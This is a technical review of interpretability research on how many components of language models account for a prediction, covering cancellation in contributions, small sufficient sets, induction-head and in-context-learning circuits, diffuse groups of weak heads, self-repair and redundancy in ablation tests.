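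The three counts below use the same contributions and are medians over 115 predictions, each a token that the model ranked first with a probability of at least 0.3. It took 53 components to reach 90% of the net total, 11,974 (about a quarter of the model's components) to reach 90% of the positive total, and 23,971 (just over half) to reach 90% of the absolute total.

The gap is this large because the contributions mostly cancel. At the median, contributions against the predicted token add up to 20 times the net, so those in favour add up to about 21 times the net. Across the 18 models in the study, the median total of opposing contributions was seven times the net.

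The number of components needed to reach a given share of the net effect hardly grows near 100%. On the models where Oskin varied the target, reaching 80% took about three quarters to four fifths as many components as reaching 90%, and reaching 99% took only 16% to 25% more than 90%. In the power-law example with exponent 1, reaching 99% took almost three times as many items as reaching 90%. Oskin attributes the small increase to the tail netting to almost nothing, but it also follows from the running total overshooting the net. In this model, the total passes 90% and 99% of the net on its way to about 21 times the net, so plenty of positive contributions are still available at both points. A net count therefore can't show diminishing returns near 100% as a recovery curve can.

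The figure of 53 also depends on other choices. Counting each attention head as one component instead of 64 lowers it to 24. More confident predictions have lower counts, so predictions with a probability below 0.3 would probably need more components. Constant outputs can also distort the count. In another training run of the same design, four attention channels wrote almost the same very large vector at every position, and the net count on one set of prompts dropped to one or two components. Subtracting each component's average output brought the count back up to 94.

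### Components a prediction can't lose

A component's share of a sum isn't necessarily what the model would lose without it, so Oskin also removed components and reran the model, starting with the largest contributor and working down the ranking. Components were removed only at the position where the model was making the prediction. The median number of removals needed to change the predicted token was 13. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components rarely changed it.

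That median leaves out predictions that never changed. In a closer check of 39 predictions, 14 stayed the same whichever top-ranked group Oskin removed, up to the full set carrying 90% of the net. In some other cases, removing a smaller group displaced a token and removing a larger group brought it back.

Removing components also lowered the logit by less than the sum of their contributions. The drop was 42% of that sum for the top 4 components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64, because the remaining components partly compensated for the removal (self-repair).

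### Eight components that suffice at one position

The opposite test keeps a few components and sets all the others at that position to zero. The kept components recompute their outputs from whatever input remains. Oskin calls the set sufficient if the model still ranks the same token first, and searches for small sets as follows:

1. Start with the shortest top-ranked group whose removal changes the prediction, or with the components carrying 90% of the net if no such group exists.
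2. Run the model with only these components at the position. If the token doesn't come first, find the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below its normal level, and add the components that normally feed it. Repeat until the token comes first.
3. Remove members that the set can do without, until removing any one of the rest would change the prediction.

The median set found by the search had 8 of the 46,080 components. This excludes the 12% of sampled predictions that the model got right with nothing kept at the position, because the starting vector was enough. On the 115 predictions where the search succeeded, eight random components never reproduced the token. The eight with the largest contributions did so on 7%, so the set that produces a prediction usually isn't the top of the contribution list.

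Oskin then applied the same methods to 12 models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, trained by other organisations. The median size of the sufficient sets ranged from 2 to 16 components. The table gives some of the results, all as medians.

| Model | 90% of the net | 90% of the absolute total | Removal changes the token | Sufficient at one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
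| GPT-2 small | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

Two components can be enough in a model with 7 billion parameters, but the test is much narrower than that sounds. The whole network still processes the rest of the text, so an attention channel in the set can collect results computed at earlier positions. In one set of 18 components that Oskin illustrates, seven are attention channels, and information from earlier text reaches the prediction only through them.

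The standard is also looser than a 90% recovery target. The right token only has to rank first, by any margin, and its probability can be far from the intact model's. The search checks each step against the known answer, so it shows that a small set exists but gives no way to predict which set it will be.

The search succeeded on 32 of 60 predictions for Qwen2.5 7B and 60 of 150 for Llama-3.2 1B, and the medians cover only those successes. In Oskin's own model, the failed searches accumulated an average of 489 components without recovering the token. If the search tends to fail on predictions that need many components, the published medians are too low for predictions in general. But the search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so some predictions where it succeeded could need fewer components than it found.

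The sufficient set is also not unique. Oskin's search succeeded almost as often when it started from random components instead, and it found sets of the same median size. About a fifth of the pairs of sets had no components in common. A prediction can therefore have a very small sufficient set and still have support elsewhere in the network.

These small counts have some independent support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard subject–verb agreement benchmark. That result covers the whole benchmark, whereas each of Oskin's sets applies to a single prediction.

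### Is the cancelling part of the answer?

Oskin argues that the absolute count is wrong because most of what it counts has nothing to do with the prediction. On this view, the cancelling contributions are a by-product of carrying information from layer to layer and keeping many different things in the same vector, and the few dozen components that make up the net contribution produce the answer.

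The best evidence for this comes from tokens that almost won. Oskin collected 100 pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. If the model used the opposing contributions to reject a particular candidate, they should be unusually strong against the token that lost, but they weren't. In Oskin's own model, the opposing contributions were 0.96 times the supporting ones for the losing token, 0.97 times for another plausible token and 1.02 times for a random one. Removing the eight components that pushed hardest against the losing token raised its logit by 0.3, compared with 0.0 for the other plausible token. The three outside models in this test also showed little difference.

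In some models, much of the cancelling is also constant. In Oskin's model, about three quarters of the contributions on both sides came from each component's average output, which doesn't depend on the text. The share was about half in GPT-2 small and only a quarter in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, where most of the cancelling changes with the text.

Oskin also fitted a fixed linear map that predicts a layer's output from its input. The map accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds when measured as a ratio of lengths, or about 55% in squared lengths, the usual basis for shares of variance. Replacing one layer with its map left the prediction unchanged in 92% of cases. These results suggest that much of what a layer does is routine. The routine part can still help to produce the answer, since the model predicted the right token about a quarter of the time when the maps supplied all of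 the updates at a position.

The strongest evidence against Oskin's interpretation comes from removing the components it treats as irrelevant. Keeping only the components that carry 90% of the net, a median of 57 in this test, reduced the predicted token's lead over its nearest rival by 10.84 logits. Keeping a random set of the same size reduced it by 36.18, but 10.84 is still a large loss for a set that supposedly accounts for nearly all of the logit. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when Oskin replaced the other components with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with values from other inputs.

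Part of the reason is that the kept components lose their own inputs. Removing the eight strongest suppliers of a typical neuron left it at 34% of its original activation. When Oskin traced suppliers back through the network, the 53 components grew to 736, or 1.6% of the model. In the outside models, the share was 1% to 3%. A component can therefore belong to the cancelling part of the final sum and still be necessary because it supplies other components.

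Zeros are also an unusually favourable replacement because, as Oskin points out, they delete the contributions against the token as well as those for it, so the kept components have less to overcome. In a separate comparison, this mattered less for sets chosen by search. The median sufficient set had 18 components when the linear maps replaced the rest and 16 when zeros did. These figures exclude predictions that the maps got right on their own.

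A sum of zero can also be the result of a computation. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the retina. Some cells respond to edges because inhibition cancels excitation wherever the image is uniform. Without the inhibition, the cells would also respond to uniform areas, and edges would no longer stand out.

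Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3". Its influence reached the output along 16,384 paths, and on these images the positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. The individual paths were about as strong as in cases where the neuron had a large net effect. On images of other digits, the same neuron consistently lowered the logit for "3". Anyone who looked only at images of a 3 would therefore wrongly conclude that the neuron had nothing to do with recognising that digit.

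This evidence comes from image and retina models, and the cancelling in language models may work differently. But it does show an kind of effect that Oskin's comparison with other tokens could miss, because it tests for opposition aimed at one token and removes eight components at a time. Thousands of small contributions could shift together from one text to another and affect which token the model ranks first, even if no small group of them had a visible effect. Ruling this out would require varying the cancelling components as a group across many prompts while leaving the main contributors' inputs intact.

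Chen, Plaat and van Stein partly separated constant background from work on the task by comparing IOI prompts with matched prompts that had three different names, and so no repeated name to detect. Components from the known circuit appeared among the important contributors much less often on the matched prompts, by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6. Components in layer 0 kept nearly all their credit, as a constant bias would. This comparison can identify contributions that don't respond to the task, but a component that does respond may still cancel against another one.

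## What has been found in the unrecovered remainder

When a circuit recovers 80% of a behaviour, the missing 20% may come from a few parts that the researchers overlooked, or from hundreds of contributions too small to notice individually. Researchers have found both. In a 2022 study of induction heads, most of the remainder could be split into parts with short descriptions. In a November 2026 study of in-context learning, some of the remainder could be split this way too, but one piece was spread over about 600 attention heads, nearly all of which had no noticeable effect on their own.

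### Induction heads in a two-layer model

An induction head helps a model repeat earlier text. Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name appears a second time and the model reaches "urs", the head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the logit for "ley". In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined two such heads in a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks.

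They used causal scrubbing, which tests a claim about what information a component uses. The researcher replaces everything the claim treats as irrelevant with its value on an unrelated text, then checks whether the model still predicts as well. They tested only tokens where repetition is a useful clue. On these, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text. The percentages below are the share of this increase that a hypothesis recovers, so they measure how much of the induction heads' contribution it accounts for.

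In the textbook account, the head's query depends only on the current token, "urs", and its value depends only on the token to be copied, "ley". The key at "ley" depends only on one first-layer head, which records there that the previous token was "urs". Together, these three claims recovered 35%.

| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
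| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads more exactly | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

First-layer heads often attend to the current token and so transform it in a predictable way. The induction heads could have learned to rely on the transformed version. For the first refinement, the team therefore let all the first-layer heads contribute, but only through their average attention across texts.

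The second refinement let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, because an induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. The third dealt with three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Averaging misrepresents them because the copies are in different places in each text. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched brought recovery to 91%, but the hypothesis no longer described what they do.

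The team then tried a more specific version, treating the three heads as if they always attended to the current token. They did this because, in the first layer, attending to another copy of a token gives the same result as attending to the token itself. This recovered 86%. The previous-token head behaves unusually after certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and on a full stop or "to". Adding a rule that marks these cases as atypical raised recovery to 89%.

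The remainder had fallen from 65% to 11%. In every row of the table, the last figure is within two points of the product of the other three (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36 in the first), so modest gaps in the account of each input compounded into a large one. The description also showed diminishing returns. One general idea about average attention added 27 points, while a list of special cases added three, and the researchers knew of other cases they hadn't covered.

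The size of the remainder also depends on how much of the computation the hypothesis specifies. The same team tested a three-layer transformer that classifies bracket sequences as balanced or unbalanced. Their first hypothesis recovered 88%. This rose to 93% after they corrected their account of two heads, which also detect whether the first bracket is an opening one. When they specified more of the computation, recovery fell to 72%.

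Neither model could have had a long tail of heads, because one had 16 heads and the other had six.

### How Qwen3-4B learns labels from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts in which each example is a short sentence followed by an arrow and a label. Complaints might get the label "bar" and compliments "foo". The last line is a new sentence with an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. Most of the work was on Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each.

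They describe the mechanism as a lookup:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the vector at its label. That position now holds a key (the class) and a value (the label).
2. At the final arrow, two heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, attend from the arrow to labels whose class matches, and copy them.
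4. Later heads and MLP blocks turn what the readers have collected into logits.

Two other parts regulate the lookup. A signal that some label has appeared twice activates the readers. Without it, they mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. About two dozen other heads, the brakes, counteract the readers' tendency to favour the most recent label.

Gao and Gao separated keys from values by changing one thing at a time. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. One nat of margin is the same size as one unit of logit difference. When they replaced an example's sentence with one from the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, and the keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 of that. When they swapped the two labels throughout, the values in the same layers accounted for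 86% of the effect.

### From 67 named heads to 189

To test whether the named heads were enough, Gao and Gao kept only those heads and the late MLP blocks at the final arrow. They replaced the output of every other head there with its average over prompts using the same labels, or with its value on another such prompt. Everything before the arrow ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the labels but not how the class information got there. When they used averages from ordinary text instead, the test did not distinguish the named heads from random ones.

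The initial circuit had 67 named heads. Removing the unnamed heads in layers 20 to 27 lowered the margin by 0.67 nats on "rare" labels such as "zorp" and "quil", and by 0.34 nats on "symbol" labels such as "foo" and "bar". To find what the circuit was missing, each of the 256 heads in those layers was removed separately. For eight of the unnamed heads, removal lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats. Four of these were readers that had ranked outside the top twenty in an earlier selection, two helped write the class of the new sentence, and two read information stored at the earlier arrows.

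This part of the remainder therefore consisted of more components of familiar kinds. Gao and Gao added those eight heads and four from the early layers, bringing the total to 79. Replacing the other heads in layers 20 to 27 then worsened performance by only 0.10 and 0.07 nats. Some of the improvement may be due to a corrected replacement value, which they introduced at about the same time.

The next table shows the results when the other heads take their values from another prompt. F is the recovered share, calculated from the published changes in margin, with F = 0 for the run that keeps no heads.

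| Heads kept at the arrow | Rare: change in margin | Rare: F | Symbol: change in margin | Symbol: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 79 | −0.47 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.59 |
| 189 | +1.26 | 2.3 | +0.89 | 2.3 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Random sets of the same size did about as badly as no heads at all. Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, measured as a plain ratio to the intact margin. That ratio is 59% on rare labels and 49% on symbols with values from another prompt, and 77% and 60% with averages.

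They also report that a 91-head set keeps 65% of the rare-label margin, but this probably isn't comparable. Its baseline with no heads is different, and the 91-head set beats the intact model by 0.46 nats on symbols. An earlier test gave a similar result, 0.49 nats, for the 79-head set, which they later traced to a faulty replacement value.

The 189-head set overshoots the intact model's margin, with an F of 2.3 where 1 would be a match. Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads in layers 20 to 35 no longer hurts and even helps, since many of them work against the right answer. The set includes more of what supports the right answer than the smaller set, but matches the intact model's margin less closely than the smaller set's F of 0.5.

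### The part that no head accounts for

The result was different in the early layers, where Gao and Gao removed the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 one at a time at the arrow. Removing one head lowered the margin by 0.037 nats, and removing each of three others lowered it by between 0.02 and 0.03. Removing each of the other 636 changed it by less than 0.02 in either direction.

Removing all the other early heads together while keeping the 79 named heads lowered the margin by about 0.35 nats on rare labels and 0.18 on symbols, roughly a third of the intact margin in both cases. Another run in the same paper gives drops of 0.29 and 0.16. Adding the four strongest early heads to the named set had barely helped, since the drops before that were 0.38 and 0.16.

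A loss of 0.35 nats spread over about 600 heads averages 0.0006 nats per head. Gao and Gao describe the total as the sum of six hundred effects of a few thousandths. If effects of that size all had the same sign, they would add up to more than a nat, so either many of them cancel or most are smaller. The loss wasn't evenly spread over the layers. On rare labels, when groups of layers were removed separately, the loss was 0.00 nats for layers 0–3, 0.09 for 4–7, 0.05 for 8–11, 0.02 for 12–15 and 0.11 for 16–19.

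Gao and Gao predicted that the early heads that mattered for rare labels would attend to the label positions. Of the top four, two attended mostly to the new sentence, one attended almost entirely to the earlier arrows, and one was mixed. They dropped the prediction and left the roles of the individual heads unexplained. They suggest that the group as a whole works out the class of the new sentence, and they treat its result as an input to the circuit.

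That is plausible, but the joint removal doesn't establish it, because replacing the output of about 600 heads could also do general damage that has little to do with classifying the sentence. The test removes nearly everything in those layers, so they can't supply a random set of similar size for comparison.

The other two models in the study differ from each other in this part of the remainder. In SmolLM3-3B, removing the unnamed heads in the first half of the network worsened predictions by 0.15 nats on rare labels and 0.13 on symbols. In Llama-3.2-3B, after Gao and Gao had added the heads from a similar screen, removing the unnamed heads from any band of layers did not worsen predictions.

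### When the labels are real words

The remainder grew when the labels had meanings of their own. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals and food "animal" and "food", then swapped the two labels. Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, about 2.87 nats, is the part that depends on the examples, and half the difference, about 2.52 nats, is the part that depends on the meanings of the label words.

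Keeping only the heads they had named so far preserved about a quarter of the part that follows the examples. They then screened the upper layers again, this time with word labels, and found 73 more heads in layers 16 to 27 and 37 in layers 28 to 35, where they had expected no more than ten. These 110 heads brought the set from 79 to 189. With all 189 included, the loss was 0.16 nats out of 2.87, compared with 2.89 for a random set of the same size.

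In this screen, the separate effects of the unnamed heads summed to −10 nats, compared with −3 for the named ones, so most of the measured support came from heads outside the original circuit. Together the sums exceed the original margin of 5.4 nats, so they can't be treated as shares of it. Either the separate effects overlap or heads with the opposite effect offset them.

Gao and Gao propose that many weak heads can raise the logit of a familiar word like "animal", while only a few reader heads can copy an arbitrary token. On symbol prompts, the weak heads attend to the same places but have little effect. So the number of heads involved in one lookup depends on what the model has to copy.

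### Weak heads that act as a group

A population is a group of components that have a clear effect together, although none has a clear effect alone. The study's clearest example is in Llama-3.2-3B. Gao and Gao removed 288 heads one at a time, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. Of these, 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. They then removed the 24 heads that had raised the margin most when removed individually, this time all together and on new prompts. The margin rose by 1.90 nats.

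| Group removed together | Largest single effect | Joint effect | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers, Qwen | −0.09 | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes, Qwen | +0.13 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers, Llama | −0.09 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes, Llama | +0.12 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

The random groups contain the same number of heads from the same layers. The 95% interval for the Llama brakes is wide, from 1.12 to 2.67, but far above the random result. The effect of the Llama readers is less certain, with an interval from −1.01 to −0.12. The readers' effect disappeared when the prompt had six examples instead of twelve, but the brakes still raised the margin by 0.57 nats.

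Removing a group of components can also show no effect because the group is too small. Among the attention heads that write a sentence's class into its label, the twenty strongest together account for 64% to 92% of the effect, and none accounts for more than 5%. Removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads.

### Why one head isn't enough

Gao and Gao argue that the model needs populations because each head can write only so much. They put an upper limit on a head's direct contribution to the margin:

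direct contribution ≤ m · ‖W Δv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

Here m is the share of the head's attention that goes to the labels, and W Δv is the difference in the head's output between copying one label and copying the other. The vector w is the direction in the final vector that favours the correct label over the other, and ρ is the scale of the final vector. If no head can contribute more than β, a margin of M needs at least M/β heads.

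In Qwen, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Changing the new sentence to the other class also moves the margin by 1.3 nats. That change needs at least four heads, because a single head can switch from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads accounted for half of the change and 46 accounted for 80%.

The arithmetic is sound, but a minimum of four or seven readers doesn't explain why there are ninety. The limit of 0.2 nats comes from measuring trained weights, and the transformer design doesn't require it. Gao and Gao trained a small transformer on a similar task, and it reached margins near 10 nats with one or two readers. The bound also covers only direct contributions, which make up about a third of the readers' effect in Qwen. The rest passes through later heads and MLP blocks.

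Gao and Gao tested the idea by amplifying a few readers, which should make up for the loss of the others if the only problem is that each reader is too weak. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on rare labels and 0.25 on symbols, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 for three random heads. But removing the other seventeen readers lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50. Quadrupling the output of the three reduced those losses only to 0.46 and 0.44, and multiplying it by eight gave worse results.

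So three strong readers can't do the work of all seventeen. Gao and Gao conclude that the others carry information the three lack. Another possible reason is that later layers can't properly use an output far outside its normal range, as the damage at a factor of eight suggests. Either way, output strength alone doesn't explain the size of the group, and Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work this way.

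### A test for a diffuse tail

These results suggest a way to check whether a tail of weak components does anything. Let e(c) be the change in the score when a researcher ablates component c alone, and E(S) the change when they ablate a whole group S. The tail is diffuse, and matters, if three things hold:

- e(c) is small for every c in S
- E(S) is large
- E(R) is close to zero for random groups R of the same size, drawn from the same layers

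The first condition establishes very little by itself. If each of 636 heads can change the margin by up to 0.02 nats, their joint effect could be anything up to 12.7 nats, even if the individual effects simply add. The second condition tests whether the tail has an appreciable joint effect. The third guards against general damage, since replacing many outputs at once may hurt a model regardless of which ones are replaced. Researchers should also choose the group on one set of prompts and test it on another, as Gao and Gao did. Otherwise the top of the ranking will include components that only looked important by chance.

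Joint ablation is necessary because the effects of removing heads one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, the separate effects of the unnamed heads on rare labels summed to −0.01 nats, but removing them together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats. Removing some of these heads alone raised the margin, but removing them no longer did so once the others were gone.

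Other checks on leftover components can miss this. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) rank components with a gradient-based score, then ablate random subsets of the low-ranked ones. For each component, they compare the average result for subsets that include it with the average for subsets that don't. From this they get an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest single effect the ranking missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add, and it doesn't bound the components' combined effect.

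Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, searched automatically for groups of heads whose attention becomes sharply focused on the same inputs, and compared them with five random groups of the same size. In OLMo 1B, ablating one group of five heads raised the loss on a copying task by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for the random groups. Ablating all 16 heads in that layer raised it by 1.78. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the intact model got only 1% of these examples right and a group no different from random ones would still beat all five about one time in six.

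Xu's failed case shows why the joint ablation is needed. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the search found a group whose shared activity was clearly above chance, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions.

### Evidence from other tasks

The nearest parallel to the populations in Qwen and Llama is in GPT-2 small. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) grouped the model's 144 heads using only their weights, by how closely each head's output directions match the directions that later heads read. One group of 30 contained all five known induction heads. Ablating those five removed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy a repeated block of random tokens, and ablating all 30 removed 94.7%. Ablating random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

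Wang says the other 25 heads have almost no effect individually and are redundant components that single-head tests miss. The result fits that description, but it doesn't show what the 25 heads do while the five induction heads are working, because they may matter only as a backup.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) found a flatter spread of effects among the heads of a model that relied on a name in its prompt as a shortcut. The ten strongest heads hold 29% of the summed positive effect, and the top twenty hold 44%. The second ten therefore hold about half as much as the first ten, whereas a power law with exponent 1 would give them less than a quarter as much. However, cutting the attention connections to the name across four layers had a far larger effect than ablating any set of heads the study tried. A behaviour that looks diffuse across heads can therefore look much more concentrated when researchers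 count connections instead.

A weak joint effect is harder to interpret. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The top ten heads together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of a full layer's effect, which the paper presents as confirmation that the behaviour is distributed. The behaviour could be spread over many more heads, but the figure would also be low if most of the effect came from other components, such as MLP blocks.

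*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that a model could answer 80% of addition prompts correctly using about 1% of its neurons (4,587), with the rest set to their average values. Roughly 700 of those neurons carried 80% of the group's direct effect. If the effects followed a power law with exponent 1, about 760 would carry that share, but one data point isn't enough to establish that they do. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, recover most of the performance on arithmetic prompts.

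A component can have a large effect on its own and still look weak when it is the only one removed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model predict "an" before a vowel. The paper tested all 64 combinations of the six, with the other neurons in their layers ablated except for some that are always active. The KL divergence from the intact model's predictions was 4.56 with none of the six, 0.68 with only the strongest, and 0.06 with all of them, so the strongest neuron alone closed about 86% of the gap. Removing it from the full six barely changed the prediction, because the other five could compensate. A screen that removed one neuron at a time would therefore have classed it as weak.

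The same problem can make a behaviour look more spread out than it is. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablated heads one at a time, and the flow of information from image to text seemed to involve many heads. The paper then scored each head while ablating many others at once. When more than half the heads were missing during scoring, fewer heads from the resulting ranking were needed to reach the same performance.

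Some low-ranked parts do nothing alone but are essential alongside others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits for one task found on different kinds of input, and separated the edges they all shared from the rest. The shared edges alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m, but only 14% in the larger Pythia-1.4b. The remaining edges alone scored zero in every model, so most of the accuracy in Pythia-1.4b depended on both sets together.

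## How redundancy and test settings change the apparent tail

A component that seems to contribute almost nothing may really be weak, or other components may compensate when a researcher removes it. Its ranking may also be wrong, and some tests damage the network in ways that resemble the effect of missing components. These effects can make the measured tail longer or shorter than the real one.

### Self-repair

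When a researcher ablates a component, later components often make up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair as follows:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the component's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in seven models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Oskin's removals, which had about half the effect that the contributions predicted, fit this pattern.

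One cause is normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the final vector by a scale S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller scale S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the old logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They treat this as a rough guide, because the shares were so erratic that they had to cap each one between 0 and 100%.

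A second cause is erasure, in which later MLP neurons partly cancel what a head has written. If a head contributes x and a neuron responds with −0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block repaired at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

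Backup heads are a third cause. In the original IOI study, some heads in GPT-2 small copied the correct name more strongly after the researchers removed the heads that usually copy it.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how these causes combine on IOI. When ten name-copying heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 units of logit difference. About 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from all other heads and MLP blocks, and the remaining 0.14 from normalisation.

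They also tested for self-repair directly, by holding the responding heads at their clean outputs so that they couldn't adjust. This table shows the results for the smallest and largest of the six Pythia models, in units of logit difference:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss when later heads can adjust | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
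| Loss with backup and suppressing heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

A researcher using only ordinary ablation would conclude that the removed heads do nothing in the 410M model. Removing a similar contribution clearly impairs the 12B model. So two models can appear to rely on a mechanism to different degrees because one repairs more of the damage. The backup can itself be spread over many heads. Covering 90% of the positive response took one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model.

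Self-repair lengthens the tail when researchers rank components by removing them one at a time, because it shrinks the measured effect of strong components and lowers their rank. Rushing and Nanda don't expect this to change the core of a circuit much. A few components matter so much more than the rest that they stay near the top even if their measured effects halve. They warn that borderline components may be wrongly included or excluded, and the tail consists mostly of these.

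Rushing and Nanda also doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the network isn't reacting to the damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the total effect. They then measured how much later components contributed to the answer, and fitted a straight line:

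contribution = own part + γ × λ

The signal's strength, λ, is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope already opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91), which counts against a backup that switches on only after a threshold.

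In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the method could test followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false task, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal, which doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector the way deleting a head does.

If they are right, some of the opposing contributions in Oskin's counts and some of the self-repair in ablation tests are the same thing. Leaving these components out of a small circuit would make its tail look shorter than it is, as with the negative name mover heads.

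### Two components that each look worthless

Redundancy can hide a component completely. Suppose a model's score of 10 depends on only six of its 100 components. Two of them, A and B, supply the same signal, worth 6, so removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged. The other four add 1 each.

Ablating only component A leaves the score at 10, because component B still supplies the signal. Ablating only B also leaves it at 10, but ablating both lowers it to 4. Each component therefore appears to contribute nothing when ablated separately, even though the two together account for 60% of the score.

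A ranking by single ablations puts the four minor components first. A and B tie with the 94 useless ones, so they could be anywhere from 5th to 100th. The recovered share F reaches 0.4 with four components and stays flat until either A or B enters, when it jumps to 1. This happens on average at about the 36th component, but five components would have been enough if either A or B had been added right after the four minor ones. The redundancy therefore made the measured curve much longer, even though it removed one component from the smallest circuit.

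Running the test in the other direction solves this problem. If a researcher starts from the corrupted run, with a score of 0, and restores only A, the score rises to 6. Restoring only B does the same, so both go to the top of the list.

This test has the opposite weakness. If the signal needed A and B together, restoring either one alone would achieve nothing, while ablating either one would cost 6. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these patterns as logic gates, with several inputs feeding one receiving component:

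| Gate | Ablate one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| OR: any input is enough | Little or no loss | Full gain |
| AND: every input is necessary | Full loss | Little or no gain |
| ADDER: inputs add up | Loss of that input's share | Gain of that input's share |

Most circuit discovery methods use ablation in the clean run, so they find the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but not all the inputs to OR gates. ACDC can keep one edge of an OR gate, because once the others are gone, removing the last one changes the output. According to Chen and colleagues, EAP finds none of an OR gate's edges, because it scores each edge while the others are intact.

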